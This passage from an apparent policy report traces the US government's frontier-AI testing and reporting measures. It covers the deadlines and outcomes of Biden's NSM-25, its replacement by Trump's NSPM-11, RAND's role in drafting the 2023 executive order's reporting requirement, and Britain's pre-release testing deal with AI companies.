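| 21 February 2025 (120 days) | NSA | Be able to run rapid classified cyber tests |
| 21 February 2025 (120 days) | Energy Department | Seek to be able to run rapid nuclear and radiological tests |
| 22 April 2025 (180 days) | AISI | Pursue tests of at least two unreleased frontier models, issue guidance and recommend benchmarks |
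| 22 April 2025 (180 days) | Energy Department | Complete initial nuclear and radiological evaluations of a frontier model |
| 22 May 2025 (210 days) | AISI, Energy and Homeland Security | Produce the roadmap for classified chemical and biological tests |
| 21 July 2025 (270 days) | AISI and Energy Department | Send the first annual reports to the president |
| 21 July 2025 (270 days) | Energy Department | Set up a pilot project for classified chemical and biological tests |

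Trump took office on 20 January 2025, 88 days after Biden signed the memorandum, so all of these deadlines fell under Trump, the earliest a month after he took office. Only two deadlines in the public text fell before the inauguration, and both were for setting up groups of officials. A group on buying AI was due by 23 November 2024, and one to coordinate the agencies' chief AI officers was due by 8 December.

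Biden's delay in signing explains only part of this. If he had met the 2023 order's deadline of 26 July 2024, the NSA and the Energy Department would have had until 23 November to build their testing systems, well within his term. But AISI's tests and guidance would still have been due on 22 January 2025, two days after he left.

### Which tasks the agencies carried out

On 20 November 2024, less than four weeks after the memorandum was signed and before its deadlines, AISI announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. AISI chaired the taskforce, and the other members came from the Defense Department (including the NSA), the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. They planned to develop tests and conduct risk assessments and red-teaming together. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute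 Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes this as putting the memorandum into practice, although Biden had not specifically asked for a taskforce. TRAINS continued after the Biden administration ended, and by May 2026 it had members from more than ten agencies.

AISI published most of the guidance for developers before the April deadline, but only as a draft. It had released a first version in July 2024, before the memorandum, and released a second on 15 January 2025 with long new appendices on cyber risks and on chemical and biological risks. The second version also gave more emphasis to "marginal risk", the extra danger a model adds to what people can already do without it. AISI accepted comments until 15 March, and NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* still describes the document as a draft.

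The test of OpenAI's o1 counts towards the two models that Biden wanted tested. The test of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet does not strictly count, because Anthropic had released that model two days before he signed. AISI's public reports on the two models gave no results for chemical weapons or autonomous malicious behaviour. The institute very probably tested a second unreleased model, given the number of evaluations it had completed by May 2026, but NIST gave no dates showing whether it did so by 22 April 2025.

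It is harder to tell what happened to the classified work. The NSA and the Energy Department both joined TRAINS, and NSA specialists had helped AISI interpret o1's hacking attempts, so some cooperation began before the February deadline, but this does not show that either agency had a rapid testing system by then. The annual reports were for the president, and Biden did not require anyone to publish them, so the lack of published reports is not evidence that the agencies failed to write them.

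Hunton's *Agencies Focus on National Security and AI Directives Pursuant to Executive Orders* describes interim guidance on foundation models that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued in late November 2024, the month after the memorandum. The guidance explained when an agency counts as having "acquired" a model, which matters because existing rules limit how agencies may collect and keep information about Americans. Acquiring a model did not necessarily mean acquiring its training data, though that depended on the facts.

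### Faster adoption, foreign spies and electricity

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, worried that US security agencies were not taking advantage of the country's global lead in AI. Many of the memorandum's assignments dealt with this problem. Defence and intelligence officials had until 22 May 2025 to recommend changes to federal purchasing rules, partly so that companies without experienced contracting staff could compete. Agencies also had to revise their hiring policies and use faster security clearances. CSIS credited the White House with choosing the right problems but noted that agencies had long struggled with all of them.

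Other provisions aimed to stop foreign governments from stealing American AI, which also served the memorandum's safety aims. White House and intelligence staff had until 22 January 2025 to recommend how the government's intelligence priorities should cover threats to AI companies and chip makers. Sullivan said this would bring more money and people to countering those threats. The committee that reviews foreign investments had to consider whether a deal would expose secrets about how to train powerful models.

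Biden had less power over the supply of computing and electricity. Sullivan spoke of adding tens or even hundreds of gigawatts of clean power, when the country had about 1,250 gigawatts of generating capacity. Congress controls the money for anything on that scale, so Biden told his chief of staff to coordinate efforts to speed up permits for data centres, power plants and transmission lines. He also declared it a national security priority to make it easier for highly skilled foreigners in AI to work in the United States.

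### The companion framework

On the same day, the White House published the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*, which limited how security agencies could use AI. The framework covered all kinds of AI systems, and the White House could amend it more easily than it could amend the memorandum.

Agencies could not use AI for certain purposes, such as removing human control from steps critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. For autonomous weapons, the framework relied on an existing Pentagon directive, 3000.09.

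Other uses counted as "high impact", including those where an AI system's output was a main basis for a decision that could seriously endanger national security, civil rights or safety. An agency had to weigh the benefits and risks of such a use, check the data, test the system, train its operators and keep monitoring the results. It also had to inventory these systems every year.

An agency's chief AI officer could waive the safeguards on several grounds, for instance if they would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer could not delegate this power and had to review every waiver each year. But the memorandum also made chief AI officers responsible for promoting AI in their agencies, an obvious weakness because the officer deciding whether to waive a safeguard would often want the system in use.

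### Safety as a way to move faster

Sullivan denied that the memorandum's safety provisions would slow adoption. "Uncertainty breeds caution," he said, arguing that agencies would experiment more once they were confident that a system was safe and reliable. CSIS added that clear rules reassure officials who might otherwise avoid AI for fear of breaking a regulation they did not know about. Trump had accepted part of this reasoning in his 2019 order on AI, which, as Shaw points out, listed concerns about safety and security among the barriers to wider use.

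This is a good defence of the framework, which told officials what they could do, but it is much less convincing for section 3.3. Testing whether a public chatbot can help someone make a pathogen does little to help an intelligence analyst use AI at work, and a worrying result might well delay that use. Such tests need to be justified separately, as a way to protect the public, and Biden also gave that reason.

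Groups concerned with AI risk paid most attention to the testing provisions. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Statement on White House National Security Memorandum* (2024) highlighted AISI's formal role as the government's contact for developers. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) wrote a memo on the biosecurity tasks.

Security analysts were more interested in competition with other countries. CSIS called the memorandum by far the most comprehensive statement yet of American strategy on AI and national security, and read most of it as a plan to outcompete China, which the text never names. The R Street Institute's *Cybersecurity Implications of the First-Ever U.S. National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence* described the memorandum as a chance to strengthen American cyber operations and keep a technological advantage over adversaries. Some conservatives were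 less satisfied with Biden's AI policy as a whole. According to Shaw, they thought it treated safety mainly as a way to prevent harm, when it should have treated safety as a way to speed up adoption.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, defended the memorandum after Trump replaced it. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* noted that Biden had emphasised human rights, civil liberties and privacy. But EPIC was comparing NSM-25 with a successor it liked much less, so its praise does not show that such groups were content with the waivers and secrecy in 2024.

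### Why the memorandum outlived the 2023 order

Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day but left NSM-25 in force for more than 16 months. NSM-25 was a separate directive, so revoking the order did not cancel it. It was, however, subject to two reviews that Trump ordered in January 2025. Recommendations from the review of Biden's security memoranda were due by 6 March, and the Council on Foreign Relations pointed out that NSM-25 also fell under the review of actions taken because of the 2023 order. In April WilmerHale reported that Trump had still not rescinded it.

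Shaw, writing before Trump announced any decision, gave two reasons why much of the memorandum might survive. It put no duties on companies, unlike the 2023 order, which the Republican platform of 2024 had promised to repeal. National security policy also tends to change less between administrations than other policy. Covington's *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024) had also predicted some continuity, partly because Trump had issued AI orders of his own in his first term. WilmerHale found that Biden and Trump agreed on faster military purchasing and on energy for data centres.

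These forecasts and early observations fit what happened, though they were not the administration's own explanation. A simpler explanation, that Trump had no replacement ready, also fits. He treated Biden's January 2025 order on AI infrastructure similarly, keeping it for six months and then revoking it with his own order on 23 July, as the legal database Counsel Stack records.

The new administration also had little to lose by leaving the memorandum in force. Shaw noted that a president can quietly tell agencies to stop carrying out parts of a memorandum without rescinding it. Some of NSM-25 was already out of date. Its definitions came from section 3 of the revoked order, and from June 2025 its main testing body had a different name and emphasis.

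### What Trump dropped, kept and changed

Trump signed NSM-25's replacement, NSPM-11, on 5 June 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) called NSM-25 outdated and said it had burdened the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates". The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) also accuses earlier administrations of excessive bureaucracy and of making the government dependent on single vendors. The memorandum has four pillars: adoption, adaptation of commercial technology, assurance that systems work and stay under control, and accountability.

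Trump dropped most of what Shaw had thought vulnerable. He removed discrimination from the risks to manage, the phrase "human rights", the provisions on skilled immigration and the plan to promote international rules for AI. He also rescinded NSM-25's "associated guidance", which presumably includes the companion framework. The public text replaces the framework's detailed limits with a ban on security agencies using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or carry out unlawful surveillance. A new policy on governing AI in national security systems was due by 3 September 2026.

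He kept much of the rest, including faster purchasing, more computing power for security agencies, special efforts to hire technical staff and help for companies protecting their models. The list of foreign threats now includes "distillation", which means training a model on the outputs of a better one to copy its abilities. Human commanders remain responsible for how their forces use AI.

The biggest additions concern the government's power over its suppliers. Security agencies must ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system the agencies depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. They must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant waivers of up to a year.

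According to Nguyen and Horowitz in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, these clauses stem from a dispute with Anthropic. The company had refused to drop contract terms that barred the Pentagon from using its model in lethal autonomous weapons or for domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for all lawful purposes, designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and turned to other vendors. NSM-25 did not address who should win such a dispute, which may help explain why the administration eventually wrote a new memorandum.

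Commentators disagreed about how much the policy had changed. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, saw more continuity than change, though he doubted that people would trust this White House to carry out the accountability provisions. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described a decisive shift from prioritizing governance to prioritizing speed. EPIC said that Trump paid "lip service" to constitutional rights while giving agencies little idea how to protect them. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster* reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded hearings on whether the rush left Americans exposed. Horowitz's reading fits purchasing and command responsibility well, but the two memoranda differ much more on testing.

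### Testing in NSM-25 and NSPM-11

| | NSM-25 | NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' main contact for testing | AISI | None |
| What agencies test | Frontier models, before and after public release | AI systems for use by security agencies |
| Main question | Could the model cause or enable serious harm? | Does the system work reliably and stay under control? |
| Dangers named | Cyberattacks; biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons; autonomous malicious behaviour | Malfunctions, attacks on AI systems, and companies or adversaries disabling or altering them |
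| Who develops the tests | AISI, the NSA and the Energy Department | The Defense Department, through the NSA, and the director of national intelligence |
| Who receives the work | The president, in annual reports on test results | The president's science adviser and the national cyber director, who review the test methods |

NSPM-11 does not mention the Commerce Department, NIST or the institute, and Trump did not send it to the commerce secretary. The test methods were due by 3 October 2026. Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross review them, and the administration later planned to have the institute's senior staff report to the same two men.

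Trump expanded security agencies' testing of AI systems for their own use and dropped the instructions for the government to test what a commercial model could do, whoever used it. Biden had already left each security agency to decide whether a system was fit for its own use, and section 3.3 expressly kept AISI out of those decisions. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, described the change as bringing testing "in-house", away from a civilian standards body. His description is right about the emphasis but doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of test.

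The nearest equivalent in NSPM-11 is a plan for the NSA and other agencies to help willing companies secure their technology, which may include joint red-team exercises. Those exercises would help protect the models from attackers but need not examine how the models could harm the public.

Trump's executive order of 2 June, issued three days earlier, had dealt with unreleased models, but its tests cover only cyber abilities. Neither document requires an agency to test new commercial models for help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, or for autonomous malicious behaviour. The institute still lists biosecurity and chemical weapons among its subjects, but since June 2026 that work has depended on the companies' voluntary agreements and the commerce secretary's instructions, without the presidential directive in NSM-25.

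## Where the reporting requirement came from

On 19 September 2023, six weeks before Biden signed the 2023 order, Jeff Alstott of the policy research institute RAND gave a Senate subcommittee six recommendations on AI. He wanted owners of large computing clusters to report them to the government, and he suggested 10^26 operations as a threshold for rules on the most powerful models. The order included both. In December, Politico reported that Alstott and his colleagues had helped the White House write it, and Senator Ted Cruz later claimed that the order "captures all six" recommendations. RAND says it helped, but Cruz overstated how much of Alstott's plan the order adopted.

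### Alstott's six recommendations

Before joining RAND, Alstott worked on technology policy at the White House, in the Office of Science and Technology Policy and on the National Security Council staff. Alstott (2023) argued in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* that the government needed to oversee a model's hardware, training run and release. Starting at release would be too late, because nobody can stop a model from spreading once its developer has put all of it online. Biological weapons were his main example. He warned that without safeguards, AI would eventually let one person cause a pandemic that killed millions.

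He recommended that the government:

1. Require owners of large clusters, such as those with more than 10,000 advanced AI chips, to report them, protect them against cyberattack and check the identity of any customer whose computation might be a training run for a powerful model.
2. Require developers of powerful models to protect them from theft and leaks during and after training. The threshold could be 10^26 operations, which Alstott described as several times larger than any system yet made.
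3. Have an independent assessor judge whether each of these models threatened national security, with reviews before training, during it and before release. The government could hold back an unsafe model until the developer fixed the problems.
4. Create a "safe harbor" in which companies and agencies could share safety and security problems and work on solutions.
5. Require sellers of made-to-order genetic material, and of the machines that make it, to verify their customers.
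6. Require screening of synthetic genetic material above a certain length, such as 50 base pairs, for sequences that could be dangerous.

The third recommendation was close to licensing. Alstott compared it to the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches, and at the hearing he spoke of giving a model "a green light or a red light", according to the transcript in the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Advanced Technology* (2023). When Senator James Lankford asked the witnesses to define "responsible AI", Alstott replied that nobody defines a responsible rocket launch either, and that regulators approve launches that point away from people's houses.

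None of Alstott's six recommendations quite matches the duty that BIS later tried to write into a rule. He wanted cluster owners to report their machines, but he did not separately ask developers to report their training plans and test results. Under his third recommendation, an assessor would have needed that information to decide whether a model could go ahead.

### How much of the plan was in the order

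The table compares Alstott's recommendations with section 4 of the 2023 order, as printed in the Federal Register. It lists the three parts of the first recommendation separately because their outcomes differed.

| Alstott's recommendation | What the order contained | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Report large clusters | A duty to report clusters above 10^20 operations per second | Adopted, with a higher threshold |
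| 1. Protect those clusters | No duty on cluster owners to do so | Absent |
| 1. Check customers who run very large computations | Instructions to propose rules on foreign customers of American cloud companies | Weakened |
| 2. Protect models above 10^26 operations | A duty to report security measures, with the same threshold | Weakened |
| 3. Independent assessment that could hold back a release | A duty to report the company's own test results | Weakened, with no power to hold back a release |
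| 4. Safe harbour for sharing problems | Nothing in section 4 | Absent |
| 5. Verify buyers of synthetic genetic material | A framework to encourage customer checks, backed by conditions on federal research funding | Weakened |
| 6. Screen synthetic genetic material | The same framework and funding conditions, with no minimum length set | Weakened |

Cruz made his claim in a letter to RAND's president, Jason Matheny, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). As evidence, he asked readers in a footnote to compare the testimony with the order. The comparison shows that Biden adopted one part of one recommendation largely as Alstott made it, and weaker versions of four others. The safe harbour was missing from the part of the order that Cruz said RAND had shaped most. Cruz was right about five of the six recommendations if "captures" means only that the order dealt with the same subject.

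The order kept the threshold from Alstott's second recommendation but changed what companies had to do. Alstott's version would have prohibited companies from leaving their model weights poorly protected, while the order let them comply by describing that poor protection accurately.

The third recommendation changed even more. Alstott wanted outsiders to assess a model repeatedly, starting before its training. Biden required companies only to report the results of their own tests, so a company could report an alarming result and release the model the same day.

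Biden put off a decision on whether to make testing mandatory. He told the Energy Department to build tools for testing whether models could produce nuclear, biological or chemical threats. He also gave the secretary of homeland security 180 days to report on which types of model might help people make such weapons. The report was to recommend how to oversee the training and release of these models, including possible requirements for safety evaluations.

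The provisions on genetic material did more than "encourage" screening. They directed agencies that fund life-sciences research to require their grantees to buy only from suppliers that followed the screening framework. This gave suppliers a commercial reason to follow it, though a supplier with no publicly funded customers could ignore it.

### Why Biden asked only for reports

Alstott was speaking to Congress, which can create new powers. He told the senators that existing agencies could handle most uses of AI, but that none had clear authority over a model that would predictably get millions of people killed. He said that authority "needs to be created" and could go to an independent agency, the Department of Homeland Security, the Energy Department or the Commerce Department, particularly BIS.

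Biden could not create that authority by executive order, but he could use the Defense Production Act to demand information. The order differs from Alstott's second and third recommendations mainly in that it required information from companies rather than controlling them. The weaker version may therefore reflect the limits of the law more than any disagreement with RAND.

An unsigned memo had made the same legal distinction between reporting and licensing, apparently months earlier. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security License Requirements* is undated, but its references suggest it was written in the spring of 2023. It proposes requiring licences to gather enough chips to train a powerful model, to train one and to release one. It lists existing laws that might help, including section 705 of the Defense Production Act (50 USC 4555), which BIS later relied on. The memo says that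 using section 705 to make companies report their hardware, "and perhaps also AI Creation", would be novel but credible. For licensing, it cites other powers, such as export controls, the secrecy rules for nuclear weapons data and conditions on federal contracts, and also recommends new legislation.

The order matched the part of this plan that called only for information. The memo shows that someone had worked out the legal route well before Biden used it, but it doesn't show who did or whether anyone at the White House read the memo.

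The memo and Alstott both warn that AI could hasten bioweapons, cyberweapons, nuclear weapons, "progressively more general intelligence, and other threats not yet conceived". Two people are unlikely to have come up with that list and that ending separately. Alstott may have written the memo or borrowed from it, or both texts may have drawn on a third. LawAI's legal study *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* also uses the memo's scheme, with the same labels, such as "AI Hardware", for the stages that the government would track and license. Several people in this field were evidently working from common material.

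### What the numbers can prove

The match between Alstott's testimony and the order is much less distinctive. The only precise technical figure they share is 10^26. The testimony does not contain the order's lower threshold for biological models, its minimum network speed for clusters or its figure of 10^20 operations per second.

The two cluster thresholds also differed. The order's was equivalent to about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, ten times as many as Alstott suggested.

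The unsigned memo suggested an even lower limit of 1,000 chips. Its threshold for licensing a training run was 10^27 "bit operations". If the author counted a 16-bit operation as 16 bit operations, that is about 6 × 10^25 ordinary operations, fairly close to the order's figure:

10^27 ÷ 16 ≈ 6 × 10^25

The memo, the testimony and the order all put the threshold for models in roughly the same place, just above the largest systems of 2023. The match is consistent with RAND having supplied the figure, but it would be weak evidence on its own, because anyone who wanted to leave existing models alone and preferred a round number could have picked 10^26.

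The dates also don't show who influenced whom. The testimony became public before the order did, but officials had probably been drafting the order for some time by 19 September. If RAND's staff were already helping them, Alstott could have taken the number from the draft.

A general resemblance between two orders is weak evidence that the same people worked on both. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), certain tasks in Trump's order of June 2026 are similar to tasks in the 2023 order that he had revoked. This does not show that Biden's advisers or RAND contributed to the later order. Trump's staff may have reused parts of the old text, or they may have arrived at similar tasks because they faced a similar problem.

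### Who else had proposed it

By the summer of 2023 the White House could have found the idea of reporting large training runs in several places. The closest match came from Anthropic (2023), which proposed in comments to the Commerce Department dated 6 June that the government "require pre-registration for large AI training runs", so that regulators would know about possible risks. The version on its website, *Charting a path to AI accountability*, says "establish" instead of "require". Both versions are closer to the order's duty on developers than anything in Alstott's list.

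OpenAI had made a vaguer suggestion earlier that year, that major governments should "have insight about training runs above a certain scale". *AI labs statements on governance*, a collection of company statements, includes this suggestion and Sam Altman's written testimony to Congress, in which he asked the government to consider licensing or registration for the development and release of the most powerful models.

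Researchers were making similar proposals. *Frontier AI Regulation*, published in July 2023, discussed licences for frontier models and recommended risk assessments before release, with outside scrutiny of how models behave. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation based in Britain, told the White House science office in its submission, *National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence*, that regulators needed "more visibility into frontier AI development". GovAI also called for cybersecurity standards and said that developers might eventually need licences.

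Alstott described his testimony as building on earlier RAND testimony by Matheny, who had presented *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) to the House science committee on 22 June.

These ideas had reached senators too. In his opening remarks at the September hearing, before Alstott spoke, Mitt Romney mentioned proposals to track powerful chips and to have experts test new models before their release, though he was not sure that tracking chips was realistic.

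The order listed the test results that companies had to report. Most of the subjects on that list were already in the companies' July commitments, so officials did not need an outside adviser to draw it up.

The most awkward precursor for RAND is a blog post by Luke Muehlhauser, who recommended one of RAND's largest grants. He led work on AI governance at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of research on AI risk. *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (Muehlhauser 2023), published on 17 April, included tracking advanced chips, licensing big clusters, strict security for frontier models, testing by an independent auditor and an antitrust safe harbour for companies working together on safety. All four of Alstott's recommendations on AI have a counterpart there, though the two on genetic material do not.

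Muehlhauser wrote that the opinions were his own and not Open Philanthropy's, and that none of the ideas were original to him. The second claim is plausible, since many people were proposing similar things. But the proposals were not all independent. Muehlhauser sat on Anthropic's board, unpaid and without shares, and Matheny was a member of the trust that helps oversee the company. Five proposals from such a small circle are weaker evidence of a broad consensus than five from people with no ties to each other.

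Even so, the White House would have known without RAND that reporting was an option. RAND's more valuable contribution would have been turning the idea into text that an official could use.

### What RAND did for the White House

Brendan Bordelon reported on that contribution for Politico in mid-December 2023. According to Cruz's letter, which relies heavily on the article, RAND's senior information scientist (Alstott's title) and other RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4. That section contains the reporting requirement, the provisions on genetic material and the instruction to prepare a National Security Memorandum.

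Politico also had a recording of an internal RAND meeting in October. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that Matheny told his staff at the meeting that RAND's analyses had "informed" new export controls and an important executive action he expected the White House to take the following week. Biden signed the order on 30 October.

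Cruz wrote that Matheny had "openly admitted" that RAND helped to draft the order. This is misleading if Cruz meant the same meeting, because Matheny was talking to his own employees, and "informed" is weaker than "drafted". The remark is still useful evidence because Matheny made it before anyone had criticised RAND's role, though a chief executive addressing staff has a reason to make their work sound important.

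RAND later described its role more modestly. According to Cruz, a spokesperson said after the Politico article that RAND had made initial recommendations for some provisions. In another statement, published in September 2025 in Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force* (2025), RAND said that Matheny himself had "no role" in crafting the order, and that its researchers had provided technical expertise and analysis "in response to requests from policymakers".

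These accounts can all be true. An official might have asked RAND how the government could learn about dangerous models, and RAND might have sent back a recommendation with draft wording, without Matheny writing any of it. RAND and its critics agree that RAND contributed to the order before Biden signed it, so that is reasonably certain. They disagree about how much text RAND supplied and whether officials had already decided what they wanted.

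If officials had already chosen a reporting duty and asked Alstott for a sensible compute threshold, he was a technical adviser, but if they had no plan and took one from him, he was helping to set policy. "Substantial" drafts could describe either case. The table gives some reason to think officials made choices of their own, because a text that simply followed Alstott's preferences would probably have required companies to secure their models.

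### Open Philanthropy's grants

RAND's work on AI had a private funder with strong views on the subject. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023 for a technology policy training programme and a research fund, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* (2023). Good Ventures is the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, Open Philanthropy's main funders. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023) describes a second gift of $10.5 million in October, the month Biden signed the order.

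These gifts total $16 million, the figure in Cruz's letter. News reports in December 2023 put the total at about $15 million, and Liberty Nation, a conservative opinion site, repeated that figure. The two figures almost certainly refer to the same gifts, with the lower one rounded down.

Cruz said that the money was for RAND's work on "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence". Open Philanthropy filed the gifts under that heading, but the October money also went to RAND's graduate school and a new centre for research on China. Open Philanthropy let Matheny decide how to spend both gifts, so it did not use them to commission a draft of the order. However, a funder that chooses a recipient whose past work it admires may not need to give instructions.

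Open Philanthropy continued to support RAND after the order. It gave $2.5 million in April 2024 (Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)* (2024)), another $5 million that year and $2.5 million in May 2025 (Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* (2025)). A further $6 million went to RAND's centre for technology and security policy, according to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Technology and Security Policy Center*. Cruz's letter identifies Alstott as that centre's director. These four gifts add $16 million and bring the total to $32 million. The later money is evidence of a lasting relationship, but RAND did not have it when Biden's staff were writing the order.

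Alstott's written testimony does not mention Open Philanthropy. According to a footnote, RAND discloses who pays for its published research, and testimony is not a research publication. It is unclear whether the April gift paid for any of his work, but senators hearing his recommendations might reasonably have wanted to know about it.

### The argument over influence

Critics of RAND's role object mainly that a private funder's priorities entered federal policy without public debate. An AI researcher quoted by Politico, and later by Liberty Nation, said RAND had gone beyond technical assistance and become an "influence operation", because it was the first to recommend key provisions when it should have been helping the administration with its own. Some also object to the philosophy of the funder, Open Philanthropy, which has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work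 out how to do the most good. Many people in the movement fear a catastrophe caused by AI.

The overlap between Muehlhauser's list and Alstott's recommendations supports this criticism better than Cruz's comparison does, because it connects RAND's proposals to the person at Open Philanthropy who recommended funding RAND. But the order left out much of what Muehlhauser wanted, including licences, security features built into chips and emergency off switches for large clusters, so if Open Philanthropy was trying to write his list into law through RAND, it only partly succeeded.

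RAND's defence is that advising the government is its job. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) reports that RAND spokesperson Jeffrey Hiday said the organisation exists to research important subjects and share that research. RAND manages four federally funded research centres. Few officials in 2023 knew enough about training large models to set a threshold without help. At the September hearing, Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon official at the think tank CSIS, described a "dramatic shortage" of AI expertise in government. Without outside help, the administration would have had to rely more on the companies it wanted to oversee.

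RAND can also point out that its proposals were public, since anyone could read and criticize Alstott's recommendations six weeks before the order appeared. That defence does not cover the draft text RAND supplied, which the public learned about only when Politico reported it, more than six weeks after Biden signed the order.

The decision was Biden's, and his staff answered to him. Ben Buchanan, a White House adviser on AI who had come from a university research centre with Open Philanthropy funding, told the Washington Examiner that he "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff" (*Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*, 2026). He was describing his own employment and did not address RAND's drafts. Biden's formal responsibility is also little guide to who influenced the order, since a president signing a long and technical order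 has to trust the people who wrote it.

Cruz also charged that the order protected "powerful and established AI companies". There was a financial connection, since Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic in 2021. His stake was reportedly worth about $500 million by 2025, when he transferred it to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict. Anthropic had also asked for the registration of training runs. But Cruz overstated the connection when he called Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of Anthropic and OpenAI, since its money came mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna, who made their fortune from Facebook.

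The reporting duty was a poor way to protect large companies, because they were almost the only ones that had to comply. A start-up training a model with less than 10^26 operations had nothing to report unless it owned a huge cluster or trained mainly on biological sequence data, for which the threshold was lower. Trade groups representing large technology companies asked BIS to reduce the burden. Cruz's argument is stronger against Alstott's third recommendation. Repeated outside assessments could have taken a much larger share of a new company's income than of OpenAI's or Google's, and a government power to hold back releases, which Biden did not adopt, might have favoured firms with good connections in Washington.

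### Cruz's letter and RAND's response

Cruz sent his letter on 13 September 2024, two days after BIS published its proposed rule. He was then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, where Democrats held the majority. He devoted much of the letter to another complaint, that the Biden administration had pressed social media companies to censor Americans and that RAND had helped through its research on misinformation. He presented the AI order as the next stage of that campaign.

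This part of Cruz's case does not match the reporting duty well. He wrote that officials would monitor every company developing, or even considering, an AI model, but the duty applied only to potential dual-use foundation models and large computing clusters. The tests named in the duty mostly concerned weapons, hacking and self-replication. The order covered the labelling of AI-generated images and text in a separate provision, which had little to do with Alstott's recommendations.

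Cruz's questions about RAND were more useful than his theory. He asked Matheny for a detailed account of RAND's work on the order, the names of everyone at RAND who had worked on it or advised the government about it, and a list of related federal grants and contracts. The Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024) reports that he also asked for a list of meetings. He set a deadline of 27 September.

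RAND does not appear to have answered in public. It may have replied privately, and its statement to Fox News a year later addresses some of the same points, but without names, dates or documents. Cruz later wrote to the Justice Department about GovAI. According to FedScoop, GovAI replied that it was "a strictly independent organisation" and would cooperate with the authorities if required.

RAND could clear up much of the dispute by publishing the drafts it sent, with their dates and the requests that prompted them. The White House's copies are presidential records, which the public cannot request until 2030, but that does not stop RAND from releasing its own. If the drafts contained details missing from Alstott's testimony, such as the network speed of 100 gigabits per second, they would be strong evidence that RAND wrote the technical core of the reporting requirement. The requests would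 show whether officials had already decided to require reports when they asked for help.

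## Where the testing agreements and the memorandum came from

The testing agreements closely followed a deal that Britain had made with OpenAI and Anthropic fifteen months earlier. White House staff wrote NSM-25 because the 2023 order, which RAND had helped with, required them to. Outside experts therefore had at least an indirect part in the memorandum, but it is harder to show that they shaped either measure directly. Critics have mostly pointed to how the White House recruited its AI advisers and to a privately funded fellowship programme, but the evidence that these influenced policy is stronger for other policies than for the agreements or the memorandum.

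### Britain's deal with the companies

In May 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind in Downing Street. He persuaded all three to let British officials test their latest models before release, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). Sunak announced the deal in June, describing it as "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes".

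Nobody had yet settled what this meant in practice. British officials asked for the models' weights, but the companies refused, partly because other governments might then ask for the same. The officials dropped the request once it was clear they could run their tests through a chat interface. They also wanted to stop the companies from watching the tests, since a company that knew the questions might adjust its model to pass. The companies agreed not to log the tests, and the testers agreed not to enter classified information. The testers could ask about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one, because a model that gives detailed advice on a harmless virus can do the same for a dangerous one.

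Under the American agreements, too, companies voluntarily gave testers access before release, and the testers apparently had no power to block a launch. It is unclear whether the American institute also copied the British terms on weights and logs, because NIST has not published the memoranda.

OpenAI and Anthropic accepted American testing in principle at Britain's AI summit in November 2023. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit*, they and seven other companies agreed to a plan for government agencies to test their next models before and after release. The plan covered agencies in the European Union and ten countries, including the United States. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* records that Britain also agreed to a partnership between its new institute and the American one. The agreements of August 2024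 put part of the plan into practice almost ten months later.

Meanwhile, the companies had kept their promises to Britain unevenly. The British institute wrote in its *Fourth progress report* that it had tested one frontier model before release and seen "real engagement" from companies. It tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the model's June 2024 release and shared the results with its American counterpart (Alder, *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*). According to *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* (Haven, 2024), Google DeepMind had also kept its promises, but it was uncertain whether OpenAI had given Britain any model before release.

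The precedent therefore explains Anthropic's decision better than OpenAI's, because the American agreement extended what Anthropic was already doing. Still, a company could cooperate with Britain without cooperating with Washington, since Google DeepMind had no agreement with the American institute until May 2026.

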